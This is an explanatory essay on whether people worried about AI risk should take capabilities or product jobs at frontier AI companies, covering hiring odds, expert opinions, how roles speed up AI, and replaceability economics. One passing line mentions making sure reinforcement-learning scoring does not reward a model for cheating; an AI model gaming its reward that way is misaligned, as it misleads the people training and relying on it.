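# Taking capabilities or product jobs at frontier AI companies as a fallback for people motivated by AI safety

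## Who faces the choice and what the case for it claims

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Each employs some people to study and reduce the dangers of its models, and many more to make the models stronger and sell them. In recent years thousands of people have tried to get into safety work because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many cannot find a safety job, and some of those have, or could get, an offer from a frontier AI company for other work, such as making training cheaper or building features for paying customers. Advisers and researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether people in this position should accept.

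A *safety role* is a job whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI. Examples include alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), testing models for dangerous capabilities, and protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft. A *capabilities role* is a research or engineering job whose main purpose is to make models more powerful, or cheaper to train and run. The clearest example is work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. A *product role* is a job building, selling or supporting what the company offers its customers. Communications, recruiting and operations jobs raise many of the same questions as product roles.

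Job titles are a poor guide to whether a role involves safety or capabilities work, so anyone weighing an offer has to ask what the team is for. Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team aims to reduce existential risk from AI, yet Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe its openings with the general title "member of technical staff". One graduate of MATS, a safety research fellowship, told MATS that their current work was "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which covers both safety and capabilities.

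### More applicants than safety jobs

The fellows at MATS, a program in Berkeley and London that pairs trainees with senior safety researchers, give some idea of who is trying to enter AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, said in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that their median age is 27, about a fifth have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already hold a doctorate. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were also trying to move into the field, at least three of whom had left stable, well-paid jobs to do it.

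Even training programmes are hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. It had accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* puts a later rate at 4.3%. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts around 3% and gives a range of 1–5% for similar programmes. SPAR, a mentored research programme, is less selective and accepted about 18% in one recent round, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). In the same log, one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer.

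Individual employers have reported application numbers for paid jobs, but there is no field-wide hiring rate. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, hiring managers said that single roles drew hundreds of applications, and one organisation counted 670 for a special projects post. These numbers are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because applications have become easy to produce everywhere, and safety employers also complain of AI-written ones. Deel, a payroll company with no connection to AI safety, received 1.3 million applications in a year and hired about 0.2% of the applicants, according to Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026).

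Employers' reasons for rejecting applicants are better evidence. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and repeatedly heard that there are too few senior people who can supervise juniors. An organisation in that position hires whoever needs the least supervision, and it trusts a reference from a known colleague over any credential. Barnes, who manages the job board at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly says that applicants with good credentials often lack the background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations don't have the management capacity to take on more people. This explains how positions can stay open for months while hundreds apply.

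A shortage of jobs is only part of the problem. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, but that many people who do some moderate retraining still fall short of the hiring bar. The number of people trying to enter the field is also growing faster than the number it employs. *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the growth in applications to MATS at 1.8 times a year and the growth in working research staff at 1.25 times. So the person facing this choice is often competent and motivated and lacks only experience, which a frontier AI company is offering to pay them to acquire.

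### Where the trainees go

*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) already discussed the worry that safety training might supply staff for non-safety work at frontier AI companies. It listed this among the criticisms that programmes like MATS had to answer, along with the complaint that they were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. None of the programmes' published figures gives the share of graduates who enter non-safety roles at these companies, which would help show how often this happens.

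MATS came closest in 2024, when it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and received replies from 72 people, 46% of those eligible. Richards reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, in a job or independently, and 1.4% (one person) were "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two more alumni gave the same answer too late to be included in the statistics. MATS records that two of these three people were working on pretraining at Anthropic. These numbers are small, but they may be an undercount, because more than half of the eligible alumni did not reply and people who have left safety work have less reason than most to answer a survey from a safety programme.

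The newer survey, for which MATS collected 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025, is less helpful. Its breakdown by cohort has one column for safety organisations and another for frontier AI companies. In the most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents are in the safety column and all 18 are in the company column, so the columns can't represent separate destinations unless nearly everyone holds two jobs. Neither column separates safety roles at AI companies from other roles there.

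Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a governance fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83). BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the phrase. These figures don't show how many of the remaining graduates went to build models.

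The best available guess comes from outside the programmes. Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, which Thomas-Walters calls the largest alumni dataset in the field. A rough estimate from that dataset puts about 30 people, or 4.5%, at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. The estimate relies on quick judgements about who counts as working in safety. It also excludes people the fellowships rejected, who are more likely candidates for a fallback job, and none of the 17 audited programmes has published a follow-up of its rejected applicants.

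### The fallback argument

A *fallback* is a non-safety job that someone takes because no safety role was available, intending to do safety work later. People who have stopped worrying about AI risk, or who only want the salary, don't need a safety argument for taking the job, but someone who still worries needs all of the following claims to be true.

1. **The job builds ability faster than the alternatives.** The usual name for what it builds is *career capital*: the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials, savings and character that make later work more effective. The comparison has to be with the person's real options. Kidd's own suggestions for people below the hiring bar were to stay in academia through a doctorate or to found a company.
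2. **The job can lead to safety work or to influence.** The person might make an *internal transfer*, a move from a non-safety team to a safety team within the same company. They might leave for a safety organisation elsewhere, or stay put and push the company towards caution.
3. **The harm done meanwhile is small.** The harm at issue is mainly *acceleration*: bringing powerful AI systems forward in time, which leaves less time to prepare for them. It could be small because the job hardly affects the pace of progress. It could also be small because of *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work had the person declined.
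4. **The person's judgement will survive.** The danger is *co-option*, a change in someone's judgement or conduct that serves the employer and that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. A co-opted employee may never make the move to safety, and may not notice having dropped the plan.
5. **Acting this way is permissible.** Even if the expected good outweighs the expected harm, some people hold that one may not help to build something dangerous in order to be useful later.

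The first four premises amount to a comparison of expected value. Let *J* be the value of the safety work the person would do after the job, *p* the chance that they ever do it, *H* the harm done in the meantime, and *A* the value of the safety work they would do by the best other route. The fallback has the higher expected value when *p* × *J* − *H* is greater than *A*. Any influence from inside adds to the left-hand side. Co-option lowers *p* and can also lower *J*, since someone whose views have drifted may do worse safety work. The fifth premise is a limit on what one may do, whatever the result of this comparison.

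The second premise has some support from employers. Hiring managers told MATS that frontier AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to fill jobs turning safety research into working systems, because those engineers already know the company's code and standards. This helps engineers who hope to move into safety, but it applies to only one kind of safety job. For research posts, the companies do consider outsiders with the right specialism or a strong commitment to the mission.

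How well the premises hold up depends on the job, so jobs at AI companies are better judged separately than as a group. An engineer who makes pretraining more efficient probably learns much that safety teams want, which supports the first premise, but the work also directly speeds up AI progress, which weakens the third. Someone in customer support may learn less that safety teams want but also do less to speed up progress.

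### What 11 experts told 80,000 Hours

The most useful early record of the disagreement is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects answers on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought best informed, chosen partly because it knew their views differed. Eleven replied, and it printed their answers in full, without names and with light edits. The collection is undated, but the answers most likely date from 2022, since one expert relies on attendance figures from a 2021 conference and another describes GPT-4, released in March 2023, as a future model.

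Three of the 11 experts are broadly in favour. Expert 1 thinks early-career technical people should probably join a leading company if they can get in and it would be their best fit, because what they learn is likely to do more good than their junior-level work does harm. Expert 8 thinks the line between safety and capabilities is often too blurred to be a useful guide, and that billions of dollars are driving capabilities work regardless. Expert 10 considers one engineer's effect on the pace of progress small and easy to outweigh, but wants employees to speak up when uncomfortable and to stay financially and psychologically able to leave.

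Five other experts give conditional answers. Expert 2 defends only safety research that also advances capabilities. Expert 4 favours taking such a job to build skills if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading about it, and otherwise opposes it. Expert 6 would consider what the work speeds up and who can see the results. Expert 7 thinks some of this work is worth doing for a large benefit of another kind, but advises scepticism by default. Expert 11 thinks the job is probably worth taking if the person can measurably improve trust between the leading companies, but that people who can't tell whether they are doing so should stay out of capabilities research.

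The remaining three are against. Expert 3's rule of thumb is not to advance capabilities, or to do it in private if one must. Expert 5 advises taking a job at a company that does not push the frontier, and objects on both moral and practical grounds to publishing or showing off advances. Expert 9 calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up progress so that a friendlier company gets there first, but acknowledges that some teams at much-criticised companies do helpful work.

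This sorting is approximate. Expert 1 also attaches conditions, opposing jobs in fundraising or in publicity that hypes a company's models, and Expert 7 could be counted as an opponent. The split of three, five and three does not reliably measure how common each view is. 80,000 Hours says only that the answers probably represent the range of views among informed people, and half of those it asked did not reply. Because the answers are anonymous, readers cannot tell which experts were paid by an AI company. The experts give reasons for their opinions, but none of the 11 offers data on what happened to people who took these jobs. The question was also broader than the fallback, since it included safety research that happens to improve models, and the answers hardly mention product roles.

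The sharpest disagreement about the fallback itself is between two of the milder answers. Expert 1 would have a junior engineer take a capabilities role for the training it provides. Expert 6 says to avoid work that tackles the bottlenecks to human-level AI, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside". They differ over how much harm a career benefit can excuse, which depends on how much one person can speed up AI progress. Expert 8 estimates from the number of authors at that 2021 conference that one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000 to the field. Expert 9 thinks the top researchers and engineers account for a large share of total progress.

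## How far different jobs speed up AI

Experts 8 and 9 were talking about researchers. Many people at a frontier AI company do other work, and much of that also speeds up AI, though less directly.

A simple model makes the routes easier to compare. Better AI methods come from people having ideas and computers testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

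(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

*Compute* is computing power, and the labour can come from people or from AI. Under this formula, 10% more research labour makes progress about 5% faster, and 10% more compute makes it about 4% faster. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli's own conclusions don't depend on them. The formula also doesn't account for a company using extra compute to train a bigger model with the methods it already has.

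### From each job to a stronger model

**Pretraining.** Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey uses the term "AGI-bottleneck" work for work that reduces the likely obstacles to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The biggest category is work that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, such as better model designs, better procedures for adjusting a model during training, arithmetic that uses fewer digits, and better hardware. An engineer who cuts the cost of training by a tenth lets the company train a larger model for the same money, and the saving can often carry over to later training runs. Expert 6 expects less effect from work that suits only today's chips or models, or that closely resembles what others are doing.

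**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining, a model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Engineers in this area write the tasks, set up the scoring and run the training, so their work also improves models directly.

**Infrastructure and chips.** Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that final training runs used less than half of research compute at all three developers it could check, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. So an engineer who keeps the machines busy, or gets more experiments out of them, can speed up research without working on a model directly. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Better chips have a wider effect,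 because a supplier that sells them to several AI companies speeds up all of them.

**Product and sales.** These jobs bring in revenue that companies use to buy compute. The compute that developers use to train models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

Anthropic's revenue from customers has quickly grown enough to cover its compute spending. In 2025, its revenue was about $4.5 billion and its compute bill about $6.8 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate from press reports, so investors had to cover the gap. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

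Some of this compute goes to answering customers' requests rather than to research. But Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue in that half-year was roughly $16 billion, so research compute came to more than a quarter of revenue. An additional dollar of sales may fund more or less research compute than this average.

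In the short run, a new customer can slow research down, because customers and researchers compete for the same scarce chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by having companies move chips from capabilities research to customers. In its illustration, research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. A salesperson would do little to speed up AI if research's share were limited like this, but without a limit the company can spend the extra revenue on more chips for both research and customers.

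**Fundraising.** Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56–63 billion before fees, enough to pay for more than a year of compute at the third-quarter rate. But one more fundraiser probably matters less now than when Expert 1 warned against such jobs. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. Lenders accept Anthropic's promise of long-term payments if its suppliers share the risk. Many of those payments will have to come from future customers' spending, so the sales team also helps the company borrow.

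**Communications and recruiting.** Publicity can speed up the whole industry, because exciting demonstrations and visible profits draw in new investors and competitors. This was one of Expert 5's main objections to showing off advances. The effect is hard to quantify, and a publicist's share of it may be small today, because investors would notice the industry's revenue growth without any publicity. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Recruiting adds research labour more directly, but the effect depends on the team. A recruiter who finds pretraining engineers speeds up AI much more than one who finds people to protect model weights.

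### Whether post-training still matters less

In its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours judged that scaling, which means training larger models with more compute and data, does the most to bring advanced AI closer. It thought post-training, including fine-tuning and building applications, contributes less because the performance of the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and better algorithms. But it added that post-training improves products, which attract investment.

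OpenAI's reasoning models soon provided strong evidence against part of this ranking. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes most of the improvement from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 to reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute. The underlying pretrained models were probably similar in quality. The same analysis concludes that, as of May 2025, extra reinforcement learning gave better returns than extra pretraining. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that governments had been writing AI laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to alternatives.

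There was good reason to expect gains from the new route to run out. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model working on a long task may write more than a million tokens (pieces of words) and then learn only whether it succeeded. That is less than one bit of information per million tokens, and the rate falls further as tasks get longer. So far this has not slowed overall progress. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the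 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Pretraining still matters. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that companies use it, with other measurements, to limit how far they go before their safety work catches up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in reply. Loss had kept falling at both companies, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

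Better coding models also help build the next generation of models. Tadepalli reports that METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after accounting for growth in research compute. Even a share well below half would undermine the 2024 reasoning that post-training improves the current model but has little effect on later ones.

So the claim no longer holds for reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, code or work independently on long tasks. An engineer who does that work now belongs in the same category as a pretraining engineer. The claim still holds for most applications, and for fine-tuning that changes a model's tone or format.

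The table ranks jobs by how much they speed up AI, from most to least, for people of similar skill and seniority. I based the ranking on the mechanisms above because the available figures cover whole companies rather than individual jobs. The order of the middle rows could easily be wrong.

| Work | How it speeds up AI | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining efficiency; reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents | Improves models and training methods directly | Lower if it suits only one model or chip, or repeats others' work |
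| Research infrastructure and chips | Allows more experiments and larger training runs | Lower if it only serves customers |
| Recruiting researchers and engineers | Adds research labour | Much lower if the hires go to safety teams |
| Major sales and fundraising | Pays for compute | Lower while chips are scarcer than money |
| Product features and applications | Adds revenue in smaller amounts | Higher if the company's own researchers use the product |
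| Publicity, customer support and general operations | Attracts investment or keeps the business running | Higher if it draws new competitors into the industry |

### Work that could count as either

Some jobs make models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen's proposal depends on companies reporting how much compute they use for capabilities work. They count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that they can't define the category crisply. This strict rule suits auditors, who have to stop companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research. Someone choosing a job needs to know whether the work would improve safety more than capabilities, which has to be judged case by case.

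A *reliability* job can mean keeping a chatbot online for customers, which is product work, or keeping training machines running, which is research infrastructure. It can also mean getting a model to finish long tasks without mistakes. This is capabilities work, because making fewer mistakes is a large part of what makes an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) more powerful.

In *human-feedback training*, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. How much this work speeds up AI depends mainly on what the raters reward. The technique has made models easier to control, but 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably also sped up the field. Expert 6 thinks making models follow instructions does little to deepen their understanding of the world, and that understanding is generally seen as a key source of the danger. This is a good defence of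 training a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests, but a weak one when the raters are experts rewarding correct solutions to ever harder problems.

*Safeguards engineering* includes building classifiers that detect misuse. These add almost nothing to what a model can do, and Dean and Larsen list them separately from capabilities research, but they can still speed up a release. Expert 8 warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads a company to deploy a model that would otherwise have been too risky. A safeguard reduces harm if the company would have released the model anyway, but if the company would have waited, the safeguard also helps end the delay.

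*Evaluation infrastructure*, the software that runs tests on models, may be the hardest case to classify. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score automatically, and a good test of dangerous hacking ability is a collection of such tasks. If the training teams can train models on these tests, the job is partly a capabilities role, whatever its title, so applicants have reason to ask who receives the tests.

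### Whether speeding up AI is harmful

The basic argument against speeding up AI is that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, and acceleration leaves less time to find out. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful and thinks it applies to the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies. Expert 4 adds that if powerful AI arrives sooner, people who care about safety have less time to rise to positions of influence, which is a problem for the fallback in particular. In the earlier expected-value comparison, acceleration raises the harm *H* and lowers *J*, the value of the safety work meant to justify the job.

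There are three main replies, and each could in principle turn acceleration into a benefit.

#### Unused computing power

If AI research slows while the world keeps making chips, a stock of unused computing power builds up, called a *hardware overhang*. A later breakthrough could then use all of it at once, and AI would improve abruptly, leaving little time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Similarly, Expert 6 says that spending more on large models now leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending when AGI is close.

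Current figures suggest the leading companies are leaving themselves little hardware to use later. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, by You's estimate. But Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably still goes to users other than frontier developers, so frontier developers could quickly acquire a large stock of it.

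Even if an overhang is likely, most jobs at these companies would not reduce it. A pretraining engineer who makes training more efficient makes the overhang worse, because each existing chip can then do more. Sales and fundraising do bring spending forward, but chip production depends partly on that spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases, mostly compute and infrastructure, and suppliers will build more because of orders like that. The argument works best for the few jobs that get companies to use existing chips sooner without improving methods or ordering more chips.

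#### A careful company in the lead

Powerful AI may be coming whatever any one company does, in which case it matters who builds it first. A careful leader could set standards that others copy. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to model capabilities, which seems to have influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leader could also use its best models to defend against other developers' models, or warn governments with evidence that only it has. If so, even a sales job at such a company might reduce risk.

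This argument only works if the company would use its lead to be careful, and Anthropic's recent statements give mixed evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic has also called for the industry to agree to slow down together, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on its use of compute that it expects would change under such an agreement. If Anthropic would slow down only if everyone else did too, its lead is less useful than the argument assumes, though the lead could still help bring about the agreement.

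Progress at one company can also speed up the others, because it can push them to hurry and because ideas leak. Expert 3 notes that if several teams each believe they are the careful one, the most wrongly optimistic of them decides what happens. The argument also supports working only for one particular company, so it doesn't apply to someone who would take a fallback job at whichever frontier company made an offer.

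#### Better models for safety research

Some safety experiments need models that can deceive, plan or check another model's work, and stronger models can do some of the research themselves. Expert 6 accepts that stronger models help with certain kinds of work, but says that weak models do little to hold back theory or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

Expert 3 gives an example of how faster AI progress can leave a safety problem unsolved. Suppose that the problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, and that humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone causes a disaster. Half the problem can be solved in those five years, so the other half requires ten years of work before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives after eight years instead of ten, only 90% of the problem gets solved in time, which may be no better than solving none of it.

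The example's conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. If AGI could cut the work from 20 years to four, the five years afterwards would be enough without any head start. So the disagreement is about how far stronger models speed up safety work, and whether companies use them for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of that month. At that ratio, most of the benefit of a better research tool goes to making AI stronger.

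### Expert 6's questions, applied to two jobs

Because these effects pull in different directions, Expert 6 prefers to judge a piece of work by six questions:

1. How much does it directly bring AGI closer?
2. Does it encourage others to invest in AGI, or in safety?
3. Does it make progress around the time of AGI more gradual or more abrupt?
4. Does it make models more or less likely to act against people's intentions?
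5. Does it make new safety research possible?
6. How will the company use the work, and who will learn about it?

The first example is an engineer who writes reinforcement learning tasks for a frontier company's coding agent. The direct effect is large, because this stage of training teaches coding, among other skills, and better coding agents speed up further research. Success also earns revenue and pushes rivals to respond. The work probably makes later progress more abrupt, because it raises what existing chips can achieve. The engineer can do some good on the fourth question, for instance by making sure that the scoring doesn't reward cheating. Safety researchers will use the improved agent, but so will capabilities researchers, who have far more compute. Keeping the tasks secret slows down imitators but not the employer. Expert 6 would avoid this sort of work by default.

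A product engineer at the same company might connect its chatbot to hospitals' appointment systems. This work doesn't make the model more capable, enable safety research or reveal research secrets. Almost all of its effect on AI comes under the second question, through hospitals' payments and the compute they fund. Expert 6 thinks that work only loosely related to AGI deserves less scrutiny, because its effects on the real-world problem and on the person's own learning probably matter more. The hospital job mostly fits that description, though its revenue goes to a company that spends heavily on research. An engineer who built the same connection at an independent software firm would bring the AI company much of the same revenue.

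## Whether someone else would have done the work

The engineer who writes training tasks for a coding agent could admit that the work speeds up AI and still defend it by arguing that a single engineer's contribution is tiny, or that the company would have hired someone else to do the same thing. Either claim can be true without the other, though people often merge them. The only person who understands an obscure piece of software may be impossible to replace and still contribute very little, while a team that makes a major breakthrough may be replaceable if a rival was about to make it too.

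Each claim, if true, reduces the harm *H* in the expected-value comparison, and the reductions multiply. If a job would bring AI forward by ten hours, but 60% of that speedup would have happened anyway, the person who takes the job is responsible for four hours.

### How much one person adds

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey based the figure of one part in 6,000 on the number of authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Expert 8 thought the safety benefit of one more concerned person learning the field, and perhaps coming to lead part of it, was probably much larger. This conclusion also relied on a belief that speeding up AI at that time would harm safety much less than being well placed later would help it. That belief is harder to hold in late 2026, when much more powerful AI may be close.

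The 6,000 authors are also a poor comparison group for someone joining a frontier AI company. They worked on every branch of machine learning, and most had no part in building the largest models. The teams that build those models are much smaller, and one more engineer on a pretraining team of 50 would add 2% to its staff.

An average also hides large differences in ability. Expert 9 describes an "extreme concentration of talent" in AI, which would make 1/6,000 far too low for the best researchers and too high for most others. Expert 9 adds that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. But people considering a fallback usually don't have a safety job to choose.

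A rough calculation converts one person's share of the work into time.

For example, a company might have 1,000 equally able researchers and employ one more for two years. If the elasticity of its research output to labour is 0.4, then 1% more labour gives 0.4% more progress. The new researcher adds 0.1% to the labour and therefore 0.04% to the speed of progress. Two years is 17,520 hours, so the company gets to the same point about seven hours sooner than if it had left the job empty.

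Published estimates can replace two of these inputs. Greenblatt's formula uses 0.55 for labour instead of 0.4. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That number includes non-research staff such as salespeople and lawyers, so there must be fewer researchers, and each one's share must be higher.

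| People sharing the work | Elasticity to labour | Time gained in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (assumed) | 0.4 (assumed) | 7 hours |
| 1,000 (assumed) | 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | nearly 10 hours |
| 5,300 (all Anthropic staff) | 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | just under 2 hours |

A similar calculation works for product roles. Suppose each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees accounts for an equal share of its revenue, and research compute rises in proportion to revenue. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, one employee then brings progress forward by about an hour and a half over two years. This estimate is probably too high for most product staff, because customers would still buy a good model if the sales team were one person smaller.

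Small experiments suggest that one engineer can matter more than these averages imply. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Anthropic spent more than that per employee per day in the first half of 2026, counting stock. But tricks that speed up training for a tiny model often fail on a huge one, and finding the ones that work takes expensive experiments as well as labour.

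Even seven hours may matter if human extinction is at stake. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the whole field moves forward by the same seven hours as the company, and that getting powerful AI a year sooner raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Seven hours then raises it by about eight in a million, or about 64,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive.

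High stakes also multiply the value of the person's later safety work, so they don't show that the fallback is a mistake. They do mean that the harm should be weighed against the benefit, even if the fraction is small. Expert 1, who favours capabilities roles for many junior people, might change this advice if convinced that advancing capabilities by a month does much more harm than advancing alignment by a month does good.

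The small fraction is also less reassuring for someone giving advice than for someone taking it. Expert 8 says that the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as major funders. A careers adviser with thousands of readers is somewhere between an individual and a major funder. If 100 of those readers took research jobs at the company in the illustration, they would bring its progress forward by about 29 days, before accounting for the people it would otherwise have hired.

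### How many jobs one more worker creates

When hundreds of people apply for a post, someone else seems certain to fill it if one of them withdraws. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) instead examines the whole labour market, and how many more people an industry ends up employing if one more person becomes willing to work in it.

The newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and a few other workers respond by going elsewhere. The size of each response depends on an elasticity:

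- *e*_D, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%.
- *e*_S, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which the number of other willing workers falls when wages fall by 1%.

Wages stop falling once the new jobs and the departures together make room for exactly one person. The new jobs account for a share of that room equal to

*e*_D / (*e*_D + *e*_S)

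With *e*_D = 1 and *e*_S = 0.5, the newcomer adds 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a job and displaces about 0.33 of a worker. With *e*_S = 2, other workers leave more readily, and the newcomer adds only about 0.33 of a job. These figures are averages over many such decisions.

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same fraction for the share of the gains from a new hire that goes to applicants. In a comment on the post, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, puts the number of extra jobs at 0.2 to 0.8 in an ordinary labour market.

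Better data would narrow this range only if economists agreed on the elasticities. 80,000 Hours cites one study of nurses that put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. If *e*_D is 1, the extremes imply 0.21 to 0.91 of an extra job. A job seeker is unlikely to find a good estimate for the market they are entering.

Software engineers at frontier AI companies could work at many other technology companies, which makes their supply elastic and lowers the number of extra jobs. But many of them badly want to work on AI and wouldn't leave over a small change in pay, which makes supply less elastic and raises the number of extra jobs.

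The number also depends on how the companies hire. Kuhn describes *threshold hiring*, in which a firm hires everyone who is good enough, however many that is. If someone turns down such a firm, it has one fewer worker. Anthropic's growth from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months would fit this pattern, but it would also fit a company that had a large fixed number of posts and filled them easily. A commenter signing as Paul replies to Kuhn that firms raise the threshold as more good people enter the industry and lower it as people leave, which partly cancels the effect of each newcomer.

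According to the 2014 analysis, firms are likely to use threshold hiring mainly for very specialised posts and rarely for junior ones. So a company would probably struggle to replace an engineer who can make training run well across thousands of chips, but could more easily replace someone in customer support. The number of applicants is a poor guide to how easily a company could fill a post. Safety organisations leave posts open for months despite hundreds of applications, and the same can happen on a capabilities team with a high hiring bar.

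Even if a company would have hired someone else, taking the job may add a worker to the rest of the industry. If someone takes a job at Anthropic and the runner-up goes to OpenAI, Anthropic's staff is no larger than it would have been, but frontier AI companies together have one more engineer. The relevant labour market for acceleration is therefore all of these companies, along with any others whose work feeds into theirs.

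#### The gap between the first and second choice

The formula assumes that all workers are equally good. In practice, a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. If *f* is the number of extra jobs from the formula, and the displaced worker would have produced a fraction *r* of the newcomer's output, the newcomer's net contribution is

1 − (1 − *f*) × *r*

If the displaced worker would have been 80% as productive, the net contribution is about 73% of the person's visible output when *f* is 0.67, and about 47% when *f* is 0.33. In the delay illustration, seven hours become about five or three, respectively. If the number of posts is completely fixed, *f* is zero and the newcomer still adds 20% of that output.

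A company's choice of candidate is weak evidence about *r*, because interviews are unreliable and the top few applicants may be almost equally good. The gap between the top applicants is likely to be widest in specialised research, where few people can do the work.

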